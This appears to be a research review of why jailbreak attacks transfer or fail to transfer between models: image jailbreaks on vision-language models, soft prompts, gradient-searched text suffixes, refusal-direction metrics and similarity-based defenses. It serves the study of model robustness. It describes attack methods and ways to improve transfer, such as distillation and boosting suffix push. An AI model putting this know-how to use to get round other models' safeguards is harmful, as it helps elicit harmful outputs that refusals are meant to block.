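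Jailbreaks are inputs that make a language model answer harmful requests it would normally refuse. Text jailbreaks often work on several language models, and adversarial images often fool several classifiers. It was therefore puzzling when Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) found, in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, that images optimised to jailbreak one vision-language model, which takes both images and text, almost never worked on another.

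### The same function in rotated coordinates

The argument starts with a source network that turns an input x into H hidden activations, φ(x), and computes the score w · φ(x), where w holds the weights of its last layer. The target network has the same activations in rotated form. If Q is a rotation matrix, the target's activations are Q⁻¹φ(x) and its weights are Qᵀw, so its score is

(Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹φ(x)) = w · φ(x).

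The rotations cancel for every input, including perturbed ones, so any change to x that fools the source also fools the target. If the attacker instead adds the same δ to both models' activations, the source's score changes by w · δ and the target's by w · (Qδ), and these two changes can be very different.

Suppose the source and target each have two hidden units, and the target's activations and weights are the source's rotated by a quarter-turn, Q. The source has weights (1, 0), and some input gives it activations (2, 1), so its score is 2. The target has weights (0, −1) and activations (1, −2) for that input, so its score is also 2. Adding (−3, 0) to the source's activations lowers its score to −1 and changes its answer. Adding the same vector to the target's activations gives (−2, −2), which leaves its score at 2. An attacker who knew Q could rotate the perturbation to (0, 3), which would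 lower the target's score to −1.

The two networks have identical input gradients, so their gradient alignment is 1. At the hidden layer, the gradients of their scores are (1, 0) and (0, −1), so the cosine between them is 0.

Gupta and colleagues allow Q to be any invertible matrix and give wᵀQ = wᵀ as the condition for equal harm. This condition guarantees equal harm for every perturbation, but a particular perturbation can do equal harm without it. An attack can also do more harm to the target than to the source. If the target's activations are a tenth as large as the source's and its weights are ten times as large, the two models compute the same function, but the same δ has ten times the effect on the target.

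### How transfer shrinks with dimension

To estimate how much of an attack carries over, Gupta and colleagues assume that Q is a random rotation or reflection, with every orientation equally likely. The source's best perturbation within an l2 budget points along w. The fraction of its effect that reaches the target is

R = w · (Qw) / ‖w‖₂²,

which is the cosine between w and a random direction. Its typical size is about 1/√H, the chance level of a cosine with hidden units in place of pixels. The perturbation is as likely to raise the target's score as to lower it. The probability of a large effect in either direction satisfies

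Pr(|R| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−(H − 1)t²/2).

For any fixed t, this limit falls exponentially as H grows. The table applies it to t = 0.1, the case where at least a tenth of the effect reaches the target.

| Hidden units, H | Average size of R | Limit on the probability that R is at least 0.1 in size |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.08 | none (the formula exceeds 1) |
| 512 | 0.035 | 16% |
| 2,048 | 0.018 | 1 in 14,000 |
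| 4,096 | 0.012 | 1 in 400 million |

With 4,096 units, even a perturbation that happens to push the target in the right direction typically needs about 80 times the budget to have the same effect on the target as it had on the source.

The bound assumes that the two networks compute exactly the same function, that everything after the attacked layer is linear, and that Q is independent of both the weights and the perturbation. Real networks satisfy none of these assumptions exactly, and Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks may differ by more than a random rotation.

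Rotation is also the wrong symmetry for a ReLU layer. The ReLU acts on each unit separately, so rotating the units usually changes the function, while reordering them does not. Reordering can also preserve much more of an attack's effect than rotation does. If the weights w come from the positive half of a normal distribution, a random reordering keeps about 64% of the effect on average, but if the weights average zero, it keeps none on average.

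### Image classifiers attacked at different depths

Gupta and colleagues trained ten ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 to about 95% accuracy, varying only the random seed. They took 20 images of one class and searched for a single perturbation that would make a network assign them to another chosen class. They optimised it against one, three, five or seven networks at once and applied it either to the pixels or to the activations at layer 1, 5, 7 or 9. The l∞ budgets ranged from 0.25 to 1.

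Pixel perturbations fooled the other networks about as often as they fooled their source networks, or slightly less often. Activation perturbations could fool their source networks just as well, but they rarely worked on the others. Some attacks at layer 1 partly transferred, possibly because the networks' activations had not yet diverged much at that depth.

Attacking more networks at once did not improve transfer. The rotation argument predicts this for activations, since a vector that fools seven networks combines seven unrelated directions, none of which has to affect an eighth. It does not explain why larger ensembles failed to help pixel attacks, although they did help in Liu and colleagues' ImageNet tests. In this case, pixel perturbations made on one network may already have transferred so well that adding networks could help little.

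The budgets make the comparison harder to interpret. If the pixels ran from 0 to 1, the smallest budget, 0.25, was about eight times the 8/255 common in CIFAR-10 experiments. A perturbation that large could contain a visible picture of the chosen class, which any competent classifier would recognise. The same budget is also not equivalent for activations, whose scale varies from layer to layer.

### Soft prompts for language models

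A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up a vector for each one. Each model has its own vectors, so this step converts the same text into each model's internal coordinates. A soft prompt skips this step because the attacker optimises the vectors directly, and they need not correspond to any real tokens.

Gupta and colleagues optimised soft prompts of 80 vectors, placed before a harmful request, to make a model comply. A soft prompt fits only models with the same vector length, so they split eight models, including versions of Llama, Qwen and Mistral, into groups with vector lengths of 2,048, 4,096 and 5,120, and compared models within each group. They repeated each attack with five random seeds and used GPT-4.1-mini to score how helpful and harmful the answers were.

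The soft prompts rarely increased harmful answers from other models in the group. But their success on the source model varied a lot between seeds, and an attack that barely works on its source model is a poor test of transfer. The comparison with text attacks is also indirect, because it relies on earlier results for text suffixes on other models.

A second experiment gives stronger evidence that internal coordinates matter. The researchers fine-tuned copies of a Llama 3 model with about 3 billion parameters, one copy on each of three datasets, and saved each copy four times during training. Including the original, this gave 13 models. Soft prompts transferred consistently among them, and many worked as well on the target as on the source.

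The researchers then compared the models' activations on 100 text samples with two measures. One was the average cosine between two models' activations for the same text. The other, centred kernel alignment (CKA), measures whether the same pairs of texts have similar activations in both models. Rotating one model's activations can change the cosine but not CKA.

| Models compared | Average cosine | CKA | Soft prompts transferred? |
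|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned versions of one model | above 0.9 | above 0.99 | consistently |
| Independently developed models | below 0.05 | about 0.4 to 0.99 | rarely |

Some independent models therefore had almost the same CKA as the fine-tuned versions but nearly perpendicular activations, as expected if they arranged texts similarly in different coordinates. However, the high CKA values may be partly an artefact. The formula in the paper's appendix does not subtract the average activation, so a large component common to all texts could push the score close to 1.

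### Images given to vision-language models

Most of the vision-language models in these experiments have three parts. A vision encoder turns the image into a list of vectors, a projector converts them into vectors that the language model can take as input, and the language model produces the answer. Developers usually take the encoder and the language model from existing systems and train the projector to connect them.

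Schaeffer and colleagues tested image attacks on more than 40 such models. They optimised each image to make a model give harmful answers to many different requests, and Claude 3 Opus scored the answers. Every image worked on the model it was made for, usually within 500 steps. In the main tests, no image worked on a model it was not optimised on, even one that shared a vision encoder or language model with the attacked model.

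Images optimised against eight models at once jailbroke all eight but no others. The researchers then looked for transfer between much more similar models.

| Relation of the target to the source | Score on the target after the attack |
|---|---|
| Same starting weights, additional training data | 40% to 60%, up from about 15% |
| Same model after three passes through the data instead of one | about 40%, up from about 30% |
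| Same starting weights, but the projector trained alone first | no transfer |

The score on the source model was about 87.5%. When Schaeffer and colleagues attacked eight models that each differed from the target in one detail of training, the score on the target was almost as high, except for the target whose projector had first been trained alone, which resisted even this attack. They concluded that the way image information enters the language model is critical to transfer, though they had no precise definition of "highly similar" models.

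Gupta and colleagues trace the failure to the projector. If each model's projector converts images in its own way, the same altered pixels become unrelated vectors in different models. They found that no two models had similar activations just after the projector for 100 CIFAR-10 images. But models built on the same language model had very similar activations in its final layer, so the language model had converted the images into a shared representation.

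They tested this in two ways. First, they used text alone to attack 16 of these models, two at a time. The success rate on the other 14 models ranged from 0% to 100%, and seemed higher when the source and target used the same language model. The vision encoder made little difference, but this test mainly compares language models because the models received no images.

Second, they optimised the projector's output vectors instead of the pixels, and these perturbations did transfer. This fits the explanation, since attacking the vectors directly removes the differences between projectors. But a real attacker must supply an image, and there may be no image that produces the required vectors in any of the models.

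### An input that behaves like a representation

The rotation argument alone cannot explain why image jailbreaks fail to transfer. Pixels are inputs, so two vision-language models that computed the same function of images and text would share every image jailbreak, even if their projectors differed. The models must therefore compute different functions, at least for the strange images these attacks produce. Image classifiers also differ in how they convert pixels, yet pixel attacks transfer between them.

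Gupta and colleagues treat text as the real data of a vision-language model and compare an image to an implant that alters the model's activations. On this view, whether an attack transfers depends on how similarly different models convert a given kind of input into activations. They also note that others have reported transferable image attacks with easier aims, such as producing toxic text or one particular answer, and leave open which difference matters most.

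Schaeffer and colleagues had suggested that images give the attacker too much freedom. There are roughly 10¹⁰⁰ possible 20-token text attacks but nearly 10²,⁰⁰⁰,⁰⁰⁰ possible 512 × 512 colour images, so it is easy to find an image that exploits the quirks of one model. This would also explain why jailbreaking eight models took no longer than jailbreaking one.

*Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) supports this explanation. It describes UltraBreak, an attack that limits the choice of images and smooths the loss, and reports much better transfer. It attributes the earlier failures to a spiky loss that made images overfit the source model. If so, differences between projectors make transfer harder but not impossible.

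Models without a separate projector can also resist transferred images. In *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024) attacked Chameleon, a family of models that converts images into discrete tokens like those used for text. Their images elicited harmful answers to over 70% of requests from the attacked model but did not transfer to other models. Gupta and colleagues suspect that models of this kind also represent images differently, but they did not test any.

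The attack may also transfer poorly because it relies on an approximation. Converting an image to tokens has no useful gradient, so Rando and colleagues replaced that step with a smooth approximation. When they restored the real conversion, the success rate on the same model fell from 70.0% to 0% for one version of the attack and from 71.3% to 47.5% for the other. An image that depends on the approximation is unlikely to work on a different model.

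### Which space the similarity refers to

Rotating a network's hidden activations and adjusting the next layer to match changes the network's internal coordinates but leaves input-gradient cosines, shared adversarial subspaces of the input and inter-boundary distances unchanged. The cosine between two networks' activations depends on those coordinates, so a value near zero does not show that the networks' input gradients are unrelated. This is less of a problem for the superposition account, because a rotation preserves the angles between features and therefore their overlaps.

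Internal similarity still matters for attacks on inputs, if the measure of similarity is unaffected by rotation. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) compared 20 language models on 10,329 jailbreak prompts. For each of 10,000 harmless prompts, the study found the 100 others with the closest activations in each model, then measured how much the models' lists overlapped. No pair of models with high overlap had poor jailbreak transfer, although jailbreaks also transferred well between some dissimilar models. The transfer of text attacks thus depends on more than a shared input space. The later version, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2026), reports that jailbreaks based on personas transfer far more often than those written in cipher, though both are text.

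Internal perturbations can also transfer if they are converted first. Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, studied steering vectors, which are vectors added to a model's activations to encourage or suppress a behaviour. The models' activations have different numbers of dimensions, so the vectors can't be copied directly. The researchers fitted a linear map between two models' output vectors for 100,000 tokens and used it to convert steering vectors from small Llama 3 models for use in one with 8 billion parameters. The converted vectors mostly had effects similar to those of the larger model's own steering vectors.

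*PRISM* (2026) describes a similar method that fits the map to two models' activations on the same harmless inputs. Both methods need access to the target's internals, which an attacker with only a source model lacks. An attacker could do without this access if the system already converts its inputs into common coordinates. *Attacking Graph Foundation Models Through Their Shared Representation* (2026) argues that in models that process networks of linked data, a map that aligns data from different domains could also let an attack transfer.

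## Jailbreak suffixes that work on several language models

A jailbreak suffix is a string of text, often meaningless to a reader, that an attacker adds to a harmful request so that a language model answers instead of refusing. A program searches for the string using a model whose weights are public. Some suffixes work on many requests, and some also work on models not used in the search.

In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) were the first to show broadly that jailbreak suffixes transfer between language models. They made some suffixes using only Vicuna, a family of open models trained on ChatGPT's answers, and one using both Vicuna and Guanaco, another open family. They then tested the suffixes on commercial models of the time with 388 new harmful requests.

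| Model | Harmful answers, no suffix | Best single suffix made on Vicuna | At least one of four suffixes works |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 34.3% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0% | 2.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0% | 0% | 2.1% |
| PaLM-2 | 0% | 31.7% | 66.0% |

The last column is the most widely quoted, but it gives the attacker four attempts at each request.

Zou and colleagues suspected that the high success rates on GPT-3.5 came partly from Vicuna's training, which made it roughly a distilled copy of ChatGPT. Image perturbations transfer better between a model and its distilled copy than between independent models. They proposed training similar copies of Claude and GPT-4 to see whether transfer improved. They also found that transfer to commercial models rose during the first half of the search, then fell as the suffix began to overfit its source models.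 Similarly, the smallest perturbations of ImageNet photographs fool their source network but few others.

### What changes when the input is text

An image attack can change every pixel slightly. Text consists of tokens, and an attacker can only replace one token with another. Write each position in the text as a list with one entry for every token in the model's vocabulary, 1 for the token that is there and 0 for all the others. The loss has a gradient h with respect to this list. Replacing token a with token b changes only two entries, so to first order the target's loss changes by

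h_b − h_a.

If two models share a vocabulary, their gradients have the same number of entries, so the cosine between them is well defined. It is much less informative than for images, however, because it compares tens of thousands of entries, while the estimated effect of replacing one token with another depends on only two. If the entries for tokens a and b are 0.1 and 0.9 in one model and 0.2 and 0.7 in another, replacing a with b raises the loss by an estimated 0.8 in the first and 0.5 in the second, whatever the other entries are. This first-order estimate may be wrong even for the source model, because replacing a token is a large change.

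Models with different vocabularies split the same text differently, and their gradients have no common coordinates. Zou and colleagues still found that attacks transfer between models that use completely different tokens, so transfer does not require common gradient coordinates.

Adversarial subspaces are not meaningful for text because a mixture of two tokens is not a token. Soft prompts do mix token vectors, but Gupta and colleagues found that these prompts rarely transfer between independently developed models.

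The perturbation budget has no close equivalent for suffixes either. A search can limit the length, but no limit makes the suffix imperceptible to a reader. This matters less than it does for images, because a harmful answer is a failure whatever the attacker wrote, while a changed photograph is adversarial only if its true label stays the same.

A decision boundary still exists between refusing and complying, but it is blurred because a language model usually chooses its words partly at random and because someone has to judge whether the answer is harmful. Angell and colleagues generated ten answers to each jailbreak prompt and scored them from 0 to 1. For nearly one prompt in five, the ten scores included both 0 and 1. One could define the boundary as the set of texts to which a model gives a harmful answer half the time, but the distance to it would still lack a natural unit, though the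 number of replaced tokens could serve as a crude one.

### Where suffixes fail to transfer

Later tests found much less transfer than the 2023 figures suggested. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, repeated the experiment on 13 open models. They measured how much adding a suffix increased the share of harmful answers, averaged over three suffixes for each set of source models. Suffixes made on Vicuna and Guanaco transferred to some models, but the average increase was zero for Gemma 7B, Llama 2 7B and one version of Starling.

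These three models had all learned to refuse through preference optimisation, which trains a model towards answers that people prefer or a reward model scores highly. Meade and colleagues then generated suffixes directly on such models, but these did not transfer consistently either, even between the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2.

The failure of suffixes to transfer within the Llama 2 family is weaker evidence of a difference between the two models than it seems. On average, suffixes made on the 13B version raised its own rate of harmful answers by only 4 percentage points, or one of the 25 requests tested. The transfer rate used for images counts only attacks that fool the source model, so it would have almost nothing to count here. Meade and colleagues also stopped every search after 24 hours, and a longer search might have found better suffixes.

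Models that had learned to refuse only by imitating example answers were far more vulnerable. Meade and colleagues fine-tuned one such Llama 2 model on the answers of the preference-trained Llama 2 7B. It gave harmful answers to 0.2% of harmful requests without a suffix, against 0% for the model it imitated, yet the search found suffixes that broke it within a few steps. Like image classifiers, two language models can therefore agree on nearly all ordinary inputs and still have decision boundaries at very different distances from those inputs.

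Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4. Their results differ from those of the 2023 work partly because the two studies judged harmful output differently. Meade and colleagues based their main results on a model trained to detect harmful content, and they describe the 2023 work as using a brittle test based on matching phrases.

*Safeguarding Efficacy in Large Language Models* (2025) reports success rates for transferred suffixes of 7.5% on Phi-2, 15.5% on GPT-3.5 and 17% on GPT-4, compared with 9% for suffixes on Llama 2 itself. It attributes the transfer to weaknesses that the architectures share. Another explanation is that GPT-4 answers some harmful requests without a suffix, as it did for 8% of those in the 2023 study.

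Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, studied a related attack in which the adversarial text sits in an email or document that an AI agent reads. The attack succeeds only if the agent carries out a particular action, such as emailing the attacker. Gradient-based strings succeeded 24.1% of the time on the small open model Qwen3-4B, but attacks made on small open models did not transfer to GPT-5. The required action makes this closer to a targeted image attack, which also transfers less often than an untargeted one. An attack that repeatedly queried GPT-5 and revised the text succeeded in about 5% of attempts.

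Success can also depend on the direction of transfer. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) found that suffixes made on Llama 3.2, which is harder to jailbreak, worked on Qwen 2.5 more often than suffixes made on Qwen worked on Llama. They also looked for the properties that make a suffix transfer.

### The refusal direction

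Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that a single direction in a language model's internal activations largely controls whether it refuses. To find it, one records the activations at the last token of many harmful and many harmless requests and subtracts the harmless average from the harmful one:

v = average(a, harmful) − average(a, harmless).

Adding this vector to the activations makes the model refuse harmless requests, and removing it suppresses refusals of harmful ones.

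Ball and colleagues used this direction to define three quantities in terms of a, the activation vector for a request alone, and a′, the vector for the same request with a suffix.

- Refusal connectivity is a · v, which measures how strongly the request alone activates the refusal direction.
- Suffix push is a · v − a′ · v, the amount by which the suffix weakens that activation.
- Orthogonal shift is the length of the part of a′ − a that is perpendicular to v.

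For example, if v is (1, 0), a is (5, 1) and a′ is (2, 5), the refusal connectivity is 5, the suffix push is 3 and the orthogonal shift is 4.

In one study, researchers made 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests on each of four models, or 10,000 suffixes per model. They then tried every suffix on the 99 requests it was not made for, which gave 990,000 combinations per model. Another language model judged the answers, and its verdicts matched a human's on 98.65% of a sample of 2,000.

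Most of this experiment is about transfer between requests within one model. The only data on transfer between models come from Llama 3.2 and Qwen, with 9,900 combinations in each direction.

The analysis used logistic regression to predict the odds that a suffix works. Each coefficient in the table is the change in the log odds when one quantity rises by one standard deviation and the others stay at their averages. The regression also allowed for some requests being easier to jailbreak than others and some suffixes being stronger than others.

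| Where the suffix was made and tried | Refusal connectivity | Suffix push | Orthogonal shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (3B) | −1.29 | 3.05 | 0.29 |
| Vicuna (13B) | −4.85 | 3.45 | −0.78 |
| Llama 2 (7B) | −1.38 | 3.61 | −0.28 |
| Llama 3.2 (1B) | −0.18 (not significant) | 1.06 | 0.53 |
| Made on Llama 3.2, tried on Qwen | −1.26 | 1.34 | 0.53 |
| Made on Qwen, tried on Llama 3.2 | −1.64 (not significant) | −0.99 (not significant) | 1.59 (not significant) |

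For a typical request and suffix on Qwen, a push one standard deviation above average raises the chance of success from about 3% to 39%. On Llama 2 the chance rises from 0.06% to 2%. The last row has no significant effects, probably because so few suffixes made on Qwen worked on Llama 3.2.

Refusal connectivity, which measures how strongly a request activates the refusal direction, can be read as how far inside the refusing region the request starts, and suffix push as how far the suffix moves it towards the boundary. Subtracting the push from the refusal connectivity leaves a′ · v, the refusal signal that remains after the suffix is added. This reading would explain why Ball and colleagues found a significant effect of refusal connectivity in only one model when they tested it alone, but in three models when the regression also included the push.

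The orthogonal shift is a less reliable predictor. On its own, it was associated with higher success in all four models, but in the joint regression its effect became negative for Vicuna and Llama 2. Some of its apparent influence therefore probably came from suffixes that also had a large push.

Ball and colleagues also found that a suffix made for one request works only slightly better on requests with a similar meaning. Similarity explained at most 4.8% of the variation in success when they measured it with the model's own activations, and at most 0.6% when they used a separate model of sentence meaning. Differences between individual requests and suffixes mattered much more. The 2023 results of Zou and colleagues show the same pattern. On GPT-4, three of their suffixes worked on 34.5%, 29.1% and 24.2% of requests. If these successes had been independent, at least one of the three would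 have worked on about 65% of requests, but at least one of all four suffixes worked on only 46.9%. Some requests must therefore be easier than others for any suffix.

### Does changing the push change transfer?

A suffix that stops a model from refusing should also weaken the signal that accompanies refusal, so a correlation between push and success is unsurprising. Ball and colleagues tested the link with two intervention experiments.

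In one, they had a model rephrase each request in ten ways and checked whether versions that activated the refusal direction more strongly were harder to jailbreak. They were, but the correlations were only −0.08 for Qwen and −0.18 for Llama 3.2, which account for less than 1% and about 3% of the variation. Rephrasing also changes other things about a request, such as its length or whether it describes a hypothetical situation.

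In the other, they generated suffixes on Llama 3.2 under an objective that also favoured a large push or a large orthogonal shift, at six strengths. The best setting for the push raised the success rate from 1.38% to 2.14% (552 to 855 of 40,000 combinations). Stronger settings lowered it below 1.38%. The best setting for the orthogonal shift raised successes from 29 to 53 of 2,000 combinations, but some of that gain may be luck, because there were few successes and the best of the six settings was chosen afterwards.

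Both experiments support a modest causal role for the refusal direction. They concern success on different requests to the same model, so neither shows that a suffix with a larger push on one model is more likely to work on another.

### Similar representations and shared jailbreaks

A suffix made on one model could push another model away from refusal if the two represent text similarly. To test this idea, Angell and colleagues compared 20 models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, ranging from 500 million to 70 billion parameters. Most of the jailbreaks they used were not suffixes.

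The similarity score is the number of nearest neighbours on both models' lists divided by the number on at least one. If two models share 59 of 100 neighbours, the score is 59/141 = 0.42. Two lists of 100 drawn at random from 10,000 prompts would share about one neighbour, for a score of about 0.005. Pairs of models rarely scored above 0.5.

Angell and colleagues measured the strength of a jailbreak as its average score over ten answers from the source model. To test how well strength on the source predicted success on the target, they calculated the probability that a randomly chosen prompt that works on the target was stronger on the source than a randomly chosen prompt that fails on the target. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. Among models with at least 14 billion parameters, this probability rose fairly steadily with the similarity between the two models' activations. The relationship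 was looser among all 20 models. They took the activations from a layer 80% of the way through each model because that layer predicted transfer best, which may make the relationship look somewhat stronger than it would on new models.

Their distillation experiment tests causation more directly and resembles the one that Zou and colleagues had proposed. For three pairs of models from different families, they fine-tuned a student model on a teacher's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. They added 5,120 of the student's own refusals to keep it from forgetting how to refuse, and they never asked the teacher a harmful question. Similarity rose by 0.10 to 0.14 in each pair. When Qwen 2.5 14B learned from Gemma 2 27B, for example, it rose from 0.28 to 0.42, or from about 44 shared neighbours to 59. Jailbreaks that were strong on the student then succeeded more often on the teacher.

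Part of this result is weaker causal evidence than it appears. Because the set of jailbreaks is fixed, the teacher's answers do not change during the experiment; only the set of prompts that count as strong on the student changes. The rise shows that the student became a better guide to the teacher's weaknesses, but this could happen simply because the student became harder to jailbreak, so that only the most powerful prompts still passed the threshold.

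The second part avoids this problem. Angell and colleagues made new suffixes on each student before and after distillation, and in all three pairs the later suffixes transferred better to the teacher. This is the best evidence that making two models more alike causes suffixes to transfer. But the experiment had no control in which the student learned from a different model's harmless answers, so it remains possible that fine-tuning on any harmless answers makes a model a better source of transferable attacks, as mild adversarial training does for image classifiers.

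### When similarity predicts the opposite

In *AnchorRep*, Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026) measured the transfer of suffixes and found that it is related to model similarity only within model families. They measured similarity with CKA and three other measures, then ranked pairs of models by similarity and by success rate. The rank correlation is 1 if the two rankings agree perfectly and −1 if they are exactly reversed.

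| Similarity measure | Pairs from the same family | Pairs from different families |
|---|---|---|
| CKA on harmful prompts | 0.91 | −0.34 |
| Variance explained | 0.72 | −0.51 |
| Representational similarity analysis | 0.74 | −0.69 |
| Distance ratio | 0.57 | −0.30 |

Across families, suffixes transferred less often between the more similar models on every measure, which doesn't fit the simple claim that similarity predicts transfer. This may be partly because the outcome was a raw success rate, which depends heavily on how easy the target is to jailbreak. If the most vulnerable models happen to represent text unusually, dissimilar pairs will show more transfer for that reason alone. Angell and colleagues' measure is less affected because it ranks prompts within each pair of models, but most of their prompts were not suffixes.

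Models in the same family are probably similar because they share training. *One Leak Away* (2025) found that a pretrained model's activations can be used to predict, with about 75% accuracy or better, which jailbreaks will transfer to a fine-tuned version that the predictor was not trained on.

Wertheizer and colleagues also tried to reduce transfer by making a model less similar to others. They fine-tuned each of five models so that its activations on harmful prompts moved away from those of another, unchanged model. In one pair, similarity measured by CKA fell by 0.63 on harmful prompts but by only 0.01 on harmless ones. Suffixes made on 19 other models then succeeded at most 1.1% of the time on any of the five. Mistral improved the most, from a success rate of 36%.

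The experiment does not isolate similarity as the cause, because the training also moved harmful prompts towards the refusal direction. A model that refuses more firmly will resist transferred suffixes whether or not it resembles their source. Direct attacks on the defended models also became less successful in 21 of 25 tests, so the models had become harder to jailbreak in general. When the researchers reduced similarity without the other training terms, transfer fell to almost zero, but the reduction was strong enough that the models also began to answer harmless requests with degraded text. This could itself explain the fall, since a model that can't write coherently can't give useful harmful answers.

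### What carries over from images

The class-mean argument of Tramèr and colleagues is the closest match between the two literatures. It uses δ_φ, half the difference between two classes' average features. If the classes are harmful and harmless requests, the refusal direction is exactly 2δ_φ. The suffix push corresponds to movement along this direction, and the orthogonal shift corresponds to movement perpendicular to it. In both settings, most of the effect comes from movement along this direction.

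The similarity to image classifiers does not extend to the input. For handwritten 3s and 7s, a single step in pixel space, computed from the data alone, produced the required movement in several kinds of model. No similar step exists for text, and nobody has derived which strings will move both of two models' activations away from their refusal directions.

Some suffixes may transfer because of what they mean. Zou and colleagues found that a few of their suffixes contained readable fragments related to the goal of the attack, unlike the noise that fools image classifiers. A plain English instruction to begin with an agreeable phrase raised GPT-4's rate of harmful answers from 8.0% to 13.1%. Any model that follows instructions could respond to such text, so shared instruction-following would explain this transfer as shared non-robust features do for images.

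Of the three ideas in this report, gradient alignment carries over least to jailbreak suffixes. Studies of these suffixes compare models' activations, not their input gradients, although the gradients could be compared between models with the same vocabulary, such as the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2. A useful test would check whether two models' gradients agree on the token replacements an attack makes, and whether that agreement predicts transfer better than the cosine similarity between the full gradients.

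The most useful activation measurement still missing is a comparison of the same suffix's push on two models. Ball and colleagues made 10,000 suffixes for each of their four models, which would be enough to calculate it. If similar representations explain transfer, a suffix's push on one model should predict its push on another, and the prediction should be better for more similar pairs of models. Researchers have divided transfer rates between robust image classifiers by the success rate of a direct attack on the same target. Doing the same here would also help show whether a suffix transfers because the models share a weakness or because the target is easy to jailbreak by any method.
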